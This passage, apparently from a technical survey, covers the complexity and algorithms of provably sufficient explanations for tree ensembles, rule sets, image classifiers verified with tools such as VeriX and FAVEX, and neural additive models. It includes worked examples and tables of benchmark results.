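The uniqueness result also requires every combination of feature values to be possible. If two features always have the same value, either can replace the other, so there can be two different minimal sets. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies when an input can be removed from a system without changing its decisions. It also shows how much the answer depends on the set of inputs considered, using a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks with four possible values each. On 510 distinct held-out images, 11 blocks determine every prediction, but on all 4¹⁶ combinations (about 4.3 billion),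 15 blocks are necessary.

Simas did not have to run the classifier on those billions of inputs, because it is a decision tree. Each path through the tree covers a box of inputs, so Simas could answer the question by comparing pairs of boxes with different predictions. For a model given as a general logical circuit, even checking whether one feature can be removed is coNP-complete.

### Ensembles and lists of rules

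Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, prove that all four of Barceló's questions have the same complexity for ensembles of trees as for ReLU networks. Computing exact Shapley values also becomes #P-hard when trees are combined. The same is true of ensembles of linear models. Combining neural networks adds no such difficulty, because a program can quickly merge them into one larger network.

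Using fewer trees makes explanations easier to check, but making the trees smaller doesn't remove the hardness, because many trees of constant size can still encode a hard problem. A program can check a sufficient explanation by trying every way of choosing one path from each tree, which takes polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. Three trees of 100 paths each give a million combinations, while 100 such trees give 10²⁰⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

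The same advice fails for ensembles of linear models. Checking a sufficient explanation is coNP-complete even with two models, because two linear conditions can force a sum to equal a target, as with the detectors in the previous section. The proof that finding a smallest sufficient explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-complete needs five models.

Treating the number of trees as a separate quantity is an example of parameterized complexity, which studies what makes a problem hard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that is a polynomial in the input size n, multiplied by a function of a parameter k. Such an algorithm can be practical for large inputs if k is small. A running time such as nᵏ is worse because the power of n grows with k.

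*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, November 2025) maps the parameterized complexity of explaining trees, rule-based models and ensembles of them, covering 2,304 combinations of problem and parameters. For a single tree, a program can find a sufficient explanation with k features by trying every set of that size. With 100 features, there are about 75 million sets of five and about 17 trillion sets of ten. The problem is W[1]-hard, so researchers don't expect to find an algorithm whose running time has a fixed exponent on the input size as k grows.

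Rules are harder to explain than trees, even though they may look simpler. A decision set is an unordered collection of rules such as "if the alarm has tripped, inspect" and "if the boiler is old and overdue, inspect", with a default output when no rule applies. The empty set is sufficient for "inspect" only if the rules cover every possible boiler, and checking this involves the same question about a formula that makes networks hard to explain. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding even a subset-minimal sufficient explanation is coNP-hard for decision sets with short rules, whereas it takes polynomial time for a tree. For decision sets, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of rules.

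For tree ensembles, the corresponding parameter is the number of trees together with their size. Many of these positive results come from one theorem about logical circuits. It applies when a circuit has a fixed number of majority votes and its wiring is simple enough, as measured by rank-width.

Ordyniak and colleagues use "global explanation" differently, to mean a set of feature values that guarantees a certain output, as when "alarm tripped" guarantees the output "inspect". A smallest global explanation in this sense is probably hard to find even for a decision tree. Global explanations of trees are therefore easier than local ones only under the earlier definition, based on which features ever matter.

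### Explanations that hold on average

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) put strict explanations and the probabilistic ones from the previous section into one framework. They give each set of features S a value v(S) between 0 and 1 and look for a small set whose value is at least δ. For a local sufficient explanation, v(S) is the probability that the output stays the same when only S is fixed. The global value is this probability averaged over all inputs. With δ = 1, both definitions become the strict ones. For contrastive explanations, v(S) is the probability that the output changes when S varies.

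Fixing an additional feature never lowers the global value, but it can lower the local one, as fixing x3 in addition to x1 did for the boiler (1,1,0). The average over all eight boilers rises from 9/16 with x1 fixed to 10/16 with both fixed, because the gains for some boilers outweigh the losses for others.

If the features are independent, the global value for sufficient explanations is also supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one it contains. In the boiler example, x3 adds 1/32 to the empty set, 1/16 to {x1} and 1/8 to {x1, x2}. The global value for contrastive explanations is submodular, so a feature adds no more to the larger set than to the smaller one.

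Because the global value never falls when features are added, removing features one at a time produces a subset-minimal explanation. For a decision tree with independent features, this takes polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding a subset-minimal local explanation of this kind is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

The method also works for neural networks if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, since a program can compute the values by running the network on the dataset's examples. Finding a smallest explanation is still difficult. For global contrastive explanations with independent features, however, adding the most helpful feature at each step produces an explanation that exceeds the smallest size by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. The bound is weaker for sufficient explanations.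 For local explanations, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

These guarantees hold only for the dataset as a whole, and an average can be high even when the results for particular inputs are poor. For example, fixing x1 and x2 in the boiler rule has a global value of 7/8, but for an old boiler with a quiet alarm, it leaves the output no more predictable than a coin toss. The minimal global explanation is also unique in the strict case, but when δ is below 1 there can be exponentially many.

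### Finding circuits

Explanations made of network components raise similar problems, which Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham study in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Bassan and colleagues cite this paper among works that find guaranteed explanations hard to compute.

The formula encoding shows one source of the difficulty. A network can encode a formula F by computing b = NOT F in its last hidden unit and outputting 1 − b. Removing every hidden unit by patching it with zero leaves a circuit that always outputs 1, which matches the full network on every input exactly when F is always true. Checking a circuit over all inputs is therefore at least as hard as checking whether a formula is always true.

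Checking a circuit on a short list of inputs is easy, because you can run both the circuit and the network. Finding the smallest circuit that passes is harder, because a network with m components has 2ᵐ possible circuits, and removing components one at a time can miss the smallest one, as in the exclusive-or example in the first section.

The search is fast under a weaker requirement, that the circuit pass the test and contain at least one component without which it would fail. If the full network passes and a circuit with no components fails, then removing components one by one, in any order, must at some point turn a passing circuit into a failing one. A program can find such a point by testing the circuit halfway along, then repeating this in the half that starts with a pass and ends with a failure. For a million components, this takes about 20 tests. The last circuit to pass before that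 point meets the requirement, but it may contain many components it doesn't need.

### What worst-case hardness does not show

A hardness result for ReLU networks means that no polynomial-time method can explain all of them, unless some widely held assumption is false. The proofs use networks built from formulas and don't show that training produces similar networks, so a particular trained network could be either hard or easy to explain.

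Tree ensembles and ReLU networks fall in the same complexity classes for all four of Barceló's questions. Yet solvers can explain large random forests quickly, while explaining large neural networks over the whole input space remains infeasible. Worst-case complexity cannot account for this difference, so it must come from the particular models that people train or from how well solvers handle each kind of model.

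An easy entry does not guarantee that people will understand a model, either. For example, a perceptron with ten thousand weights is easy to query but hard to read. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and note that the ranking depends on the questions chosen. The table is most useful to someone who already knows which question they need to answer.

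### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture about one such problem, 3-SAT. The input to 3-SAT is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of up to three variables or their negations to be true, and the problem is to decide whether all the conditions can be met at once. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

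In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both algorithms can also count the solutions.

The entries in the tables, including NP-, Σ₂ᴾ- and #P-hardness, do not change, because the new algorithms still take more than polynomial time and whether P equals NP remains open. But the claim that explaining a model must take exponential time is no longer supported. For example, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* describes ensembles as exponentially less interpretable than the models they combine, but its theorems show only that, under standard assumptions, the gap is larger than any polynomial.

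Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that a claim can still be true after losing its support. He also explains that the new algorithm does not improve on existing ones for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. One of these problems is subset sum, which several of the hardness proofs for linear models rely on. The best algorithms for it still take about 2ⁿᐟ² steps.

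Translating a ReLU network into 3-SAT also adds variables for its internal computations. Any saving therefore depends on the size of the whole network, and this approach may be no faster than trying every combination of a few dozen features.

The parameterized results are affected in a similar way. The hypothesis implied that finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points requires time that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. This was a strong reason to think that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. That argument no longer holds, but nobody has shown that these problems are fixed-parameter tractable, and the hardness proofs remain valid.

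The refutation makes no practical difference so far for software that explains models. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

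## Image classifiers: proving which pixels settle a prediction

To check a sufficient explanation of a decision tree, a program searches the paths that end in another class. A neural network has no such list of paths, so *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) keeps the deletion algorithm from the section on trees but replaces the path search with a call to a verifier. VeriX frees a pixel only if the verifier proves that the label can't change. Otherwise, it adds the pixel to the explanation.

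MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so one explanation takes 784 verification queries, one per pixel. When the verifier finds a counterexample, it returns an altered image that the network labels differently, which shows why the pixel has to stay fixed. Explanations of digits contain a lot of black background because changing those pixels can also change the label. For a handwritten 2, turning some background pixels white could make the network output 0 or 3.

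### Why the claim covers only a small region

The explanations of trees held for every combination of feature values. Requiring this for images makes explanations very long (about 500 of the 784 pixels even for the tiny networks of 2018) and the queries too hard for larger networks. VeriX and its successors therefore use sufficiency with a distance limit, where each free pixel can change by at most ε.

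If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.05 lets a pixel change by up to 5% of the full range. The survey *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, treats an explanation with a radius as a different kind of explanation, because the label is guaranteed by a condition that includes a distance as well as the fixed features.

The restriction removes one of the main advantages of sufficient explanations. In the loan example, two applicants who shared the stated reasons could not get opposite decisions. Under the restriction, two images can agree on every pixel in the explanation and still get different labels if they differ by more than ε at some other pixel.

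### Bounding a network with straight lines

Verifiers usually begin with linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and let p and q be the changes to them, measured in units of ε, so that each lies between −1 and 1. The network has two hidden units,

a = max(0, p − q) and b = max(0, p + q),

and the predicted class leads its only rival by a margin of 2.5 − a − b. The label stays the same as long as the margin is positive.

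If both pixels vary, p − q and p + q each lie between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that a and b are each at most 2, so it can't rule out a margin of −1.5. Linear relaxation keeps track of how a and b depend on the pixels. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1, which joins its values at the two ends. Therefore

a ≤ (p − q)/2 + 1 and b ≤ (p + q)/2 + 1, so a + b ≤ p + 2 ≤ 3.

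The two q terms cancel, and the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is better than −1.5 but still doesn't prove the label is safe. In fact the label is safe, because a + b never exceeds 2 and the true margin never falls below 0.5.

With these bounds, the deletion algorithm first lets only the first pixel vary. The same calculation gives a margin of at least 0.5, so the algorithm frees that pixel. When both pixels vary, the lower bound is −0.5, which leaves open whether the label can change, so the algorithm keeps the second pixel fixed. The resulting explanation has one pixel, although the empty set would have been enough. It is still correct, since fixing the second pixel does guarantee the label. Loose bounds can only make an explanation longer than necessary. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the true margin is too, so the algorithm never frees a pixel wrongly.

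A verifier can remove the slack by splitting a ReLU into its two cases, a method called branch and bound. If p − q is negative, a is 0 and b is at most 2. If p − q is not negative, the verifier splits on the sign of p + q, and a + b is either p − q or 2p, both at most 2. All three cases give a margin of at least 0.5, so the program can free both pixels. A network with thousands of ReLUs can produce too many cases to check, so verifiers need a time limit.

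Wu and colleagues measured how looser bounds affect explanations of real networks. With Marabou, a verifier that searches through the cases, and a radius of 5%, explanations of MNIST digits averaged 181 pixels and took 175 seconds. With a verifier that only propagates linear bounds, the explanations averaged 331 pixels and took 106 seconds. The sizes were much closer on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, where the radius was 0.5% and explanations averaged 357 pixels with Marabou and 385 with linear bounds. At such a small radius, linear bounds alone are often tight enough.

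### Fewer queries and smaller networks

The size of a VeriX explanation depends on the order in which VeriX tries the pixels. Its first version starts with the pixels whose deletion or reversal least affects the network's confidence. On MNIST, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. Finding the smallest possible explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, so the methods in this section look for subset-minimal explanations and rely on a good order to keep them small.

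*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which uses bounds to choose the order in which it tests pixels. For each pixel, it computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies within the radius, then tests the pixels with the highest bounds first. It also tests pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can vary, one query replaces several; if not, VeriX+ splits the batch in half and tries again. Batching doesn't change the explanation, because the order stays the same. Wu and colleagues report that explanations were up to 38% smaller on GTSRB and took up to 90% less time on MNIST.

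Another way to save time is to make each query easier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrink the network by merging hidden units that behave alike. Their program replaces these units with the range of values they could have contributed to the next layer. The reduced network therefore outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's output for that class. If the predicted class wins even in the worst case within these ranges, it also wins in the original network, so an explanation that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original.

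In the two-pixel example, suppose only q varies. Both a and b then lie between 0 and 1, so the program can remove both units and still prove a margin of at least 0.5. If both pixels vary, the ranges extend to 2 and the proof fails. The program then looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the label changes there, the pixel belongs to the explanation. If the counterexample works only on the reduced network, the program restores some of the merged units and repeats the query. This procedure is called abstraction and refinement. Bassan and colleagues start with 10% of the units and add 10% at a time.

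If both methods run to the end, they reach the same explanation as the ordinary deletion algorithm, but sooner. The average time fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and from about six and a half hours to under three on GTSRB. Bassan and colleagues also checked explanations from Anchors, the sampling-based tool, and found that only 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. This test is fairer than the one in *VeriX*, which replaced the parts of an image outside the explanation with parts of other images. Those changes are much larger than the ones VeriX's own guarantee covers.

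### FAVEX: reusing earlier work

The queries in a deletion run are nearly identical, since each usually frees just one more pixel than the last. FAVEX, by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, takes advantage of this. It works as follows:

1. Let each pixel vary alone and compute a lower bound on the margin between the predicted class and its closest rival. Put the pixels with the highest bounds first.
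2. Test all the pixels as one batch, and halve any batch that fails. Batches get a tenth of the usual time limit.
3. Once a query about a single pixel fails, stop using batches and test the remaining pixels one by one. By this point, long runs of removable pixels are unlikely.
4. Start each branch-and-bound search from the cases that the previous query ended with, unless there are too many of them.
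5. Look for a counterexample near the altered image that came closest to changing the label in the previous query, varying only the newly freed pixels.

De Palma and colleagues first tested FAVEX on small networks with two hidden layers. They compared it with the batch search of VeriX+, using the same verifier and pixel order for both, so the explanations are the same size. Each row below is an average over 100 images.

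| ReLUs | Dataset | Radius | Pixels in explanation | Batch search | FAVEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 | GTSRB | 0.05 | 352 | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 | GTSRB | 0.1 | 287 | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 198 s | 14 s |

Most of the gain comes from the fifth step. A quick counterexample settles a query without any branch and bound.

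On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time. De Palma and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs, and allowed 60 seconds per query. With the usual definition of an explanation, the verifier found no counterexamples. Every pixel in the explanation was included because a query had timed out, so the results didn't show which of those pixels mattered.

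FAVEX uses a revised definition that divides the pixels into three groups. The *invariants* are pixels that the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the label. The *unknowns* are pixels that the verifier ran out of time to decide. The usual algorithm then holds an undecided pixel fixed, but FAVEX lets it keep varying in later queries, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. The *counterfactuals* are pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample, meaning that the label can change when such a pixel varies along with the invariants and unknowns. Fixing the unknowns and counterfactuals still guarantees the label, and if the verifier never times out, the definition reduces to the usual one.

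| ReLUs | Dataset | Radius | Usual definition | Revised definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | MNIST | 0.25 | 248 unknown, 45 min | 160 counterfactual, 94 unknown, 10 min |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 unknown, 150 min | 210 counterfactual, 252 unknown, 19 min |
| 230,000 | MNIST | 0.25 | 452 unknown, 239 min | 207 counterfactual, 249 unknown, 74 min |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 unknown, 425 min | 467 counterfactual, 266 unknown, 109 min |

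The averages for the larger network come from only three images per dataset. FAVEX was also faster than earlier algorithms under the revised definition. For the larger network on MNIST, the batch search was slower than testing pixels one by one (153 minutes versus 133), because batches rarely succeed when more than half the pixels are in the explanation.

A counterfactual pixel is weaker evidence than a pixel in a subset-minimal explanation, because the change of label may also depend on changes to the unknown pixels. If those were held fixed, changing the counterfactual pixel might not change the label. The order of testing also affects which pixels are classed as counterfactual and which as unknown. On the smaller network with CIFAR-10, using the VeriX+ order raised the number of counterfactuals from 210 to 262, while the total hardly changed.

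De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their method is far from practical use. Explanations still take on the order of an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters, and those networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify. The largest network they tested has 17 million parameters, and they call such networks small compared with those in many real applications.

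### FAME: freeing pixels in batches without an order

A program can't free two pixels together just because each is harmless alone, since changing both might flip the label. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles this with the linear bounds, which put an upper limit on the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. It calculates how much changing each pixel could raise that limit. In the two-pixel example, the bound a + b ≤ p + 2 makes the limit p − 0.5. For the unchanged image this is −0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5 before the rival could catch up. Changing q doesn't raise the limit, but changing p can raise it by up to 1, so *FAME* can free q but not p. Because these increases add up, the program can check a whole batch of pixels by comparing their total increase with the margin.

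With more than two classes, each rival has its own budget, and choosing the largest batch that stays within all of them is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. FAME uses a greedy rule instead:

1. Assume that at most k of the remaining pixels vary at once, and compute linear bounds for that case. The bounds are tighter when k is small.
2. Free the pixel whose largest share of any rival's budget is smallest. Continue until no other pixel fits or the batch has k pixels.
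3. Try every value of k and keep the largest batch.
4. Compute new bounds with that batch free, and repeat until no batch fits.
5. Test the remaining pixels individually, again with linear bounds.

The greedy rule came within nine pixels of an exact knapsack solver on average and was about ten times as fast in a single round. The result is minimal only relative to the linear bounds, so a stronger verifier might free more pixels.

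To measure how far the result is from a minimal explanation, FAME frees each remaining pixel in turn, along with those already free, and tries to change the label. If this attack succeeds, the pixel must stay in the explanation. The number of pixels for which it fails is the worst-case gap, since at most that many could still be removed. VeriX+ then tests those pixels with Marabou. The table shows average explanation sizes and times for four small networks, with a radius of 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on GTSRB.

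| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | Worst-case gap | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 pixels, 14 s | 225.1 pixels, 9 s | 44.2 | 224.4 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 pixels, 57 s | 122.1 pixels, 6 s | 104.1 | 113.5 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 pixels, 56 s | 332.7 pixels, 5 s | 11.9 | 332.7 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 pixels, 185 s | 322.4 pixels, 7 s | 219.6 | 322.4 pixels, 138 s |

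FAME alone is faster than the VeriX+ baseline on all four networks and gives smaller explanations on three of them. Its explanations can be smaller even though they aren't guaranteed to be minimal, because an image has many subset-minimal explanations and the one VeriX+ finds depends on the order in which it checks pixels.

The exact step removed fewer than nine pixels on MNIST and none on GTSRB, so most of the large worst-case gap for the convolutional networks seems to come from weak attacks rather than unneeded pixels in the explanations. The explanations could still contain more unneeded pixels than the exact step removed if Marabou ran out of time on some queries, because VeriX+ keeps any pixel it can't decide.

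Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with residual connections, which carry values past some of the layers. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network. With a radius of 2/255, a single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The full procedure adds a last step that can only free more pixels, but they report an average of 241 free pixels for it and don't explain the drop. The average explanation therefore contains 548 or 783 pixels, depending on which figure is right, and either is more than half the image. Nobody knows how many of those pixels are needed, because no exact verifier can handle the network.

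### How much a small radius can explain

The size of an explanation depends heavily on the radius. For the MNIST network in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012. For one handwritten 0 in *VeriX*, all the pixels could change together within a radius of 1% without changing the prediction, so the empty set was a sufficient explanation. Explanations are in this sense least informative for the most secure predictions. FAME's averages exclude images like this one, whose label cannot change within the radius.

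Some radii are smaller than the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. These files usually store 256 levels, so the gap is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bassan and colleagues used a radius of 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because their network was not very robust. If the network's inputs use that scale, the region contains no other image that such a file could store. Even for changes this small, the explanations still contained about 308 pixels on average after 1,000 seconds.

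A pixel outside the explanation is irrelevant only to changes within the radius, so a larger change, such as painting it white, might flip the label. An explanation at a tiny radius therefore mostly describes how slight noise could change the label, and its size partly reflects how close the image is to another class. It does not necessarily show what makes the network classify an image as a stop sign, but Wu and colleagues found that explanation size helps to detect wrong predictions and images unlike the training data.

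There is some evidence that these explanations also pick out the right object. On GTSRB, 93% of the pixels in Bassan and colleagues' explanations lay within the marked area of the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. But GTSRB images are cropped closely around the sign, so even randomly chosen pixels would often fall inside it.

FAVEX's revised definition deals with queries that time out. It doesn't change the role of the radius, but it makes larger radii more practical. At a radius of 0.25 on MNIST, which allows changes of about 64 brightness levels, De Palma and colleagues show a digit whose counterfactual pixels trace a recognisable change into another digit, while the usual explanation covers much of the image. They could hardly have used a small radius there, because training had made the network robust to changes of up to 0.2. The larger radius makes the claim more meaningful, but the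 verifier leaves hundreds of pixels undecided.

Another option is to keep the whole input space but not require fixed pixel values. Kolárik and colleagues describe "space explanations", which can be any formula that guarantees the class. In one of their examples, a network has three inputs between 0 and 4, and x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 guarantees the first class. This formula covers far more inputs than fixing x₁ and x₃ at particular values, because it lets a higher value of one make up for a lower value of the other. For an image, though, such a formula could involve hundreds of pixels, and few people would be able to read it.

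## Neural additive models, built so that explanations can be proved

Image classifiers are hard to explain partly because the effect of one pixel can depend on all the others. In a neural additive model, features cannot affect each other in this way. Each feature has its own small neural network, which takes that feature as its only input and returns a number, and the model adds these numbers to a constant β₀:

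score(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A classifier of this kind outputs "yes" if the score is at least 0. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced these models in 2021 as a neural version of generalized additive models, which traditionally add up smooth curves.

Since each fᵢ has one input, a plot of it shows how much each value of the feature adds to the score. The boiler rule fits this form, with 2 added for a tripped alarm, 1 for being old, 1 for being overdue, and a constant of −2. But no additive model can compute "inspect if exactly one of two warning lights is on". For that rule, f₁(0) + f₂(1) and f₁(1) + f₂(0) would both have to be higher than f₁(0) + f₂(0) and f₁(1) + f₂(1), which is impossible because the first two sums and the last two have the same total.

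### Bound, sort and add up

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a smallest sufficient explanation, not just a subset-minimal one. It extends the method for linear classifiers, which fixes the features that could shift the score most. A feature's worst drop, the most it can lower the score, is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the lowest value of fᵢ within radius ε of xᵢ. If a loan applicant's score is 2, so that the answer is "yes", a set of features is sufficient exactly when the worst drops of the *other* features add up to no more than 2.

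Suppose the worst drops of features A, B, C and D are 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. To free as many features as possible, we start with the smallest drops. A, B and C add up to 1.7, and adding D would bring the total to 3.3, so {D} is a smallest explanation. If the deletion algorithm tries the features in the order D, C, B, A, it frees D and A, for a total of 1.9, and returns {B, C} instead.

The proof that sorting works is an exchange argument. Swapping a feature in any sufficient explanation for a free feature with a larger worst drop lowers the total drop of the free features, so the new set is sufficient too. Repeating this leads to a set of the same size that contains the features with the largest drops, so the program only needs to consider such sets.

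For a linear classifier, the worst drops follow directly from the weights. A neural network's curve can have a narrow dip anywhere, so the program needs a verifier:

1. **Bound.** The verifier gives a range for the lowest value of each curve. The program tests whether the curve stays above the middle of that range, keeps the half that contains the lowest value, and repeats. It can do this for all features in parallel.
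2. **Sort.** Once the ranges for the worst drops no longer overlap, the program can put the features in order without knowing the exact drops.
3. **Add up.** The program frees features in that order, starting with the smallest drop. Each time, it checks with the verifier that the whole model's label cannot change.

The last step takes at most one query per feature. A binary search is faster, because fixing more features never destroys sufficiency. With 30 features, five queries are enough. The number of queries in the first step depends on how close together the worst drops are. Bassan and colleagues prove that the total number of queries grows at most linearly with the size of the model in bits, whereas an ordinary network can require exponentially many. In practice, three queries per feature were often enough to sort the features.

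### What makes a single curve hard

Queries about neural additive models can still be hard. A ReLU network with one input can unpack a number into its binary digits and evaluate a logical formula on them, so finding the lowest point of a single curve is NP-hard in the worst case. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that checking a sufficient explanation over continuous inputs is coNP-complete for neural additive models, just as for ordinary networks. Finding the smallest explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ordinary networks but easier for neural additive models, where it is in Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems.

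The difficulty disappears if each feature has only a few possible values, because the program can try each feature's values separately. With 20 features of 10 values each, that takes 200 evaluations, while an ordinary network has 10²⁰ combinations. Sorting ages into bands, for example, makes explanations easy to compute no matter what kind of model produces the curves. A program can also find the smallest explanation in polynomial time if the curves are splines, which are made of simple polynomial pieces, because it can calculate their lowest points directly.

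Determining whether a feature ever affects the classification is easier when the inputs are continuous. For a spline model, a program only needs to check whether the feature's curve is flat. If it isn't flat and the model can produce both outputs, the other features can bring the score close enough to the threshold that changing this feature changes the classification. With discrete inputs, the score may jump past the threshold without ever coming close, and the problem is coNP-complete.

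### Results on three datasets

Bassan and colleagues tested their algorithm on models that classify tumours (Breast Cancer) and predict whether people will repay loans (Credit and HELOC). They compared it with two versions of the deletion algorithm, one using a fixed order and one starting with the features to which the model is least sensitive. Each figure is an average over 50 inputs.

| Dataset | Features | Radius | New algorithm | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
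|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.01 | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 20 | 0.5 | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| HELOC | 23 | 0.5 | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On Credit, the deletion algorithm found explanations of almost the smallest possible size when it used a good order. On HELOC, the new algorithm was the slowest of the three. The large gap on Breast Cancer may be partly due to the time limit of 600 seconds. The deletion runs exceeded it on average, so many probably stopped before removing everything they could.

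People usually read additive models from curves plotted through sample points. To test whether samples are enough, Bassan and colleagues replaced every verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced test points. This took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of the explanations on Credit and 25% on HELOC. It isn't clear how many of these failures came from dips in the curves between sample points, because a thousand points cover one curve well but cover little of the input space when a check involves many features at once.

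### When features interact

Refaeli and colleagues study additive models whose components can take several features:

F(x) = b + the sum of f_T(x_T) over all components T,

where T is a set of features and x_T is their values. The order of the model is the number of features in its largest component, so a plain neural additive model has order 1.

Components that share features can no longer be minimized independently. Suppose each feature assigns a person to one of two teams, and each pair of rivals has a component that subtracts 1 from the score if they are on different teams. Finding the lowest score means separating as many pairs of rivals as possible, which is the NP-hard problem max-cut. Checking a sufficient explanation is therefore coNP-hard even when components contain only two features.

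Refaeli and colleagues state that, for some constant order, finding the smallest explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, as it is for neural networks in general. They do not determine the order, so their theorem does not settle whether pairs are enough to make the problem this hard. The proof also needs a repair, because it uses formulas in which every term has at most a fixed number of variables, but one term must contain all the variables, so the whole formula can have no more than that fixed number.

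### Separate copies of a shared feature

Asking for a stronger guarantee can make the problem easier. Refaeli and colleagues illustrate this with three yes-or-no features and two components, f₁₂ and f₂₃, which share x₂. The input is (1,0,1), and the proposed explanation fixes x₁ and x₃.

| x₂ | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 either way, so the explanation is sufficient. *Strong sufficiency* requires the label to stay the same even if each component has its own copy of x₂. With x₂ = 0 in f₁₂ and x₂ = 1 in f₂₃, the score is −4, so this explanation is not strongly sufficient. Real inputs are the cases in which the copies agree, so every strongly sufficient explanation is also sufficient, but it may contain more features than are needed for sufficiency.

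In return, the worst drops can be added again. When x₂ is free, f₁₂ cannot fall further and f₂₃ can fall by 5, which is more than the score of 1.

Sorting no longer works, because a drop now depends on which *combination* of a component's features is free. Refaeli and colleagues use an integer program instead, which is an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. It has two kinds of variables, each either 0 or 1:

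- bᵢ is 1 if feature i belongs to the explanation.
- c_{T,U} is 1 if U is exactly the set of free features in component T.

The solver minimises the sum of the bᵢ. The constraints require one set U for each component, consistent with the bᵢ, and limit the total of the corresponding worst drops to |F(x)|. For a model with 22 features and a component for each feature and each pair of features, the problem has 990 variables.

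The exact drops are unknown, so the solver runs twice. It first uses upper bounds on the drops to find an explanation that is guaranteed to be strongly sufficient, then uses lower bounds to find a lower limit on the size of any strongly sufficient explanation. If the first explanation's size equals this limit, it is a smallest one. Otherwise, the verifier halves the ranges and the solver runs again. The number of rounds grows at most linearly with the size of the model, but each round includes NP-hard problems.

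### Merging components that overlap

The second approach keeps the ordinary definition of sufficiency but restricts the model. The program merges all components that share a feature, directly or through a chain of other components. The resulting groups share no features, so none has to be copied, and the same integer program finds a smallest sufficient explanation. In the example, f₁₂ and f₂₃ become one group. Its score is 1 for both values of x₂, so the worst drop is 0 and the program accepts the explanation.

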